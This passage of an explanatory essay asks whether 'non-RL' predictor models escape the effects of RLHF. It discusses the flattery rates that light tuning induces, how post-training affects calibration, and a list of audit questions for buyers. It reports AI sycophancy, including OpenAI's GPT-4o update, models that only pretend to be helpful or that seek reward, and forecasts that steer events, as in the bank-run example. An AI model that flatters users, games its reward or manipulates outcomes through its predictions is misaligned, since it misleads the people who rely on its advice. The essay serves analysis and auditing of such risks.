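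Demand for a predictor-only model may also come from outside the chat market. If LawZero's first product is a guardrail, its customers will be companies that want a component to estimate the probability of harm. Their users will never see that component, so it doesn't have to be pleasant to talk to, which removes one of the main commercial reasons for RLHF.

### Is a lightly tuned model close enough?

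A reader might object that a little RLHF hardly matters because the developer penalises movement away from the pretrained model, so the finished product is still mostly a predictor, with more polite responses.

This has mathematical support. With such a penalty, the ideal result of RL has the same formula as the ideal teacher in the earlier derivation on distillation. Hubinger and colleagues cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that interprets it as Bayesian updating. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward r acts as evidence, and a larger penalty b makes the update weaker. On this reading, a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, but it has learned one more fact about the text it predicts.

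The extra fact is the problem because, if the reward comes from raters, the model now predicts an answer *that raters would like*. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the pretrained model flattered the user 20% of the time, and RL with b = 0.5 raised that to 65%. With b = 2, the tuning is four times lighter and the model flatters the user 29% of the time. That is much closer to the original rate, but the tuning still increases flattery, which is the change the user has most reason to fear.

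An average can also hide a large change on a few questions. Suppose RL leaves 99 questions in 100 untouched and has the full effect of b = 0.5 on the other one, where the user is hoping for a particular answer. The average KL divergence from the pretrained model is then about 0.005, a hundredth of its value on that one question. The model would look barely changed by this measure, yet it would flatter most of the users who were hoping for flattery. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o also looked good in the company's standard evaluations.

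The derivation also doesn't guarantee that real RLHF produces this ideal. Training might instead create an agent that seeks reward, and even if it produces a predictor, the developer can't be sure what it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would score well.

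Light RLHF is probably close enough for a summary or a translation, but it isn't safe to assume so for a forecast the user has a stake in.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The most direct evidence on this point concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers it considers 70% likely turn out to be right about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

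ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. The loss of calibration may also be partly superficial. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that raising an RLHF model's sampling temperature, which spreads its probabilities back out, largely corrected its poor calibration.

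*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding beyond exam questions. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each open-ended question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took each group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, and instruction tuning with RL systematically broke the calibration. Chain-of-thought reasoning also broke it, so leaving out RL doesn't by itself ensure good calibration.

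RL can also improve it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.40, so honesty pays. Ordinary RL made calibration worse in their experiments, while this reward improved it without a loss of accuracy. A well-calibrated model may therefore have had a great deal of RL, and a calibration test can't certify that it had none.

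Calibration also doesn't guarantee much of what people want from a neutral adviser. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but almost useless. A model can give sound probabilities when asked for a number and still produce prose that flatters the user or mentions risks selectively.

Calibration also doesn't show whether a model is steering events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A forecast can also influence events less deliberately. Suppose savers read a model's forecast about their bank. If it gives a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it gives 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the harmless one. In Scientist AI, separate code would choose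 between such forecasts using explicit, audited criteria.

### Questions for a buyer or regulator

A seller who claims that a model is "non-RL" should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Which weights produce the answer?** A router may send some requests to another model, and a second model may rewrite or filter the output.
2. **Where did those weights start?** If the developer began with another company's model, the buyer needs that model's training history too, as far back as it goes.
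3. **Did anyone score the model's own outputs and train on the result?** The answer should cover DPO and fine-tuning on selected samples as well as anything the developer calls RL.
4. **Who wrote the fine-tuning examples?** If models wrote them or supplied token probabilities, were those models trained with RL?
5. **How much of the pretraining and mid-training text came from AIs?** Does it include agent transcripts, and does the data mark them as such?
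6. **How did the developer choose the final checkpoint, the data mixture and the system prompt?** Choosing them by user approval brings in a preference for pleasing answers without any RL step.
7. **What happens to users' ratings and conversations after release?** A model can start out as a predictor and lose that status in its first update.
8. **What can an outsider check?** Behavioural tests may expose a false claim but can't prove a true one. Training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints are better evidence, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes these for its OLMo models. If a service claims to run published base weights unchanged, an auditor can send the same prompts to both and compare the token probabilities.
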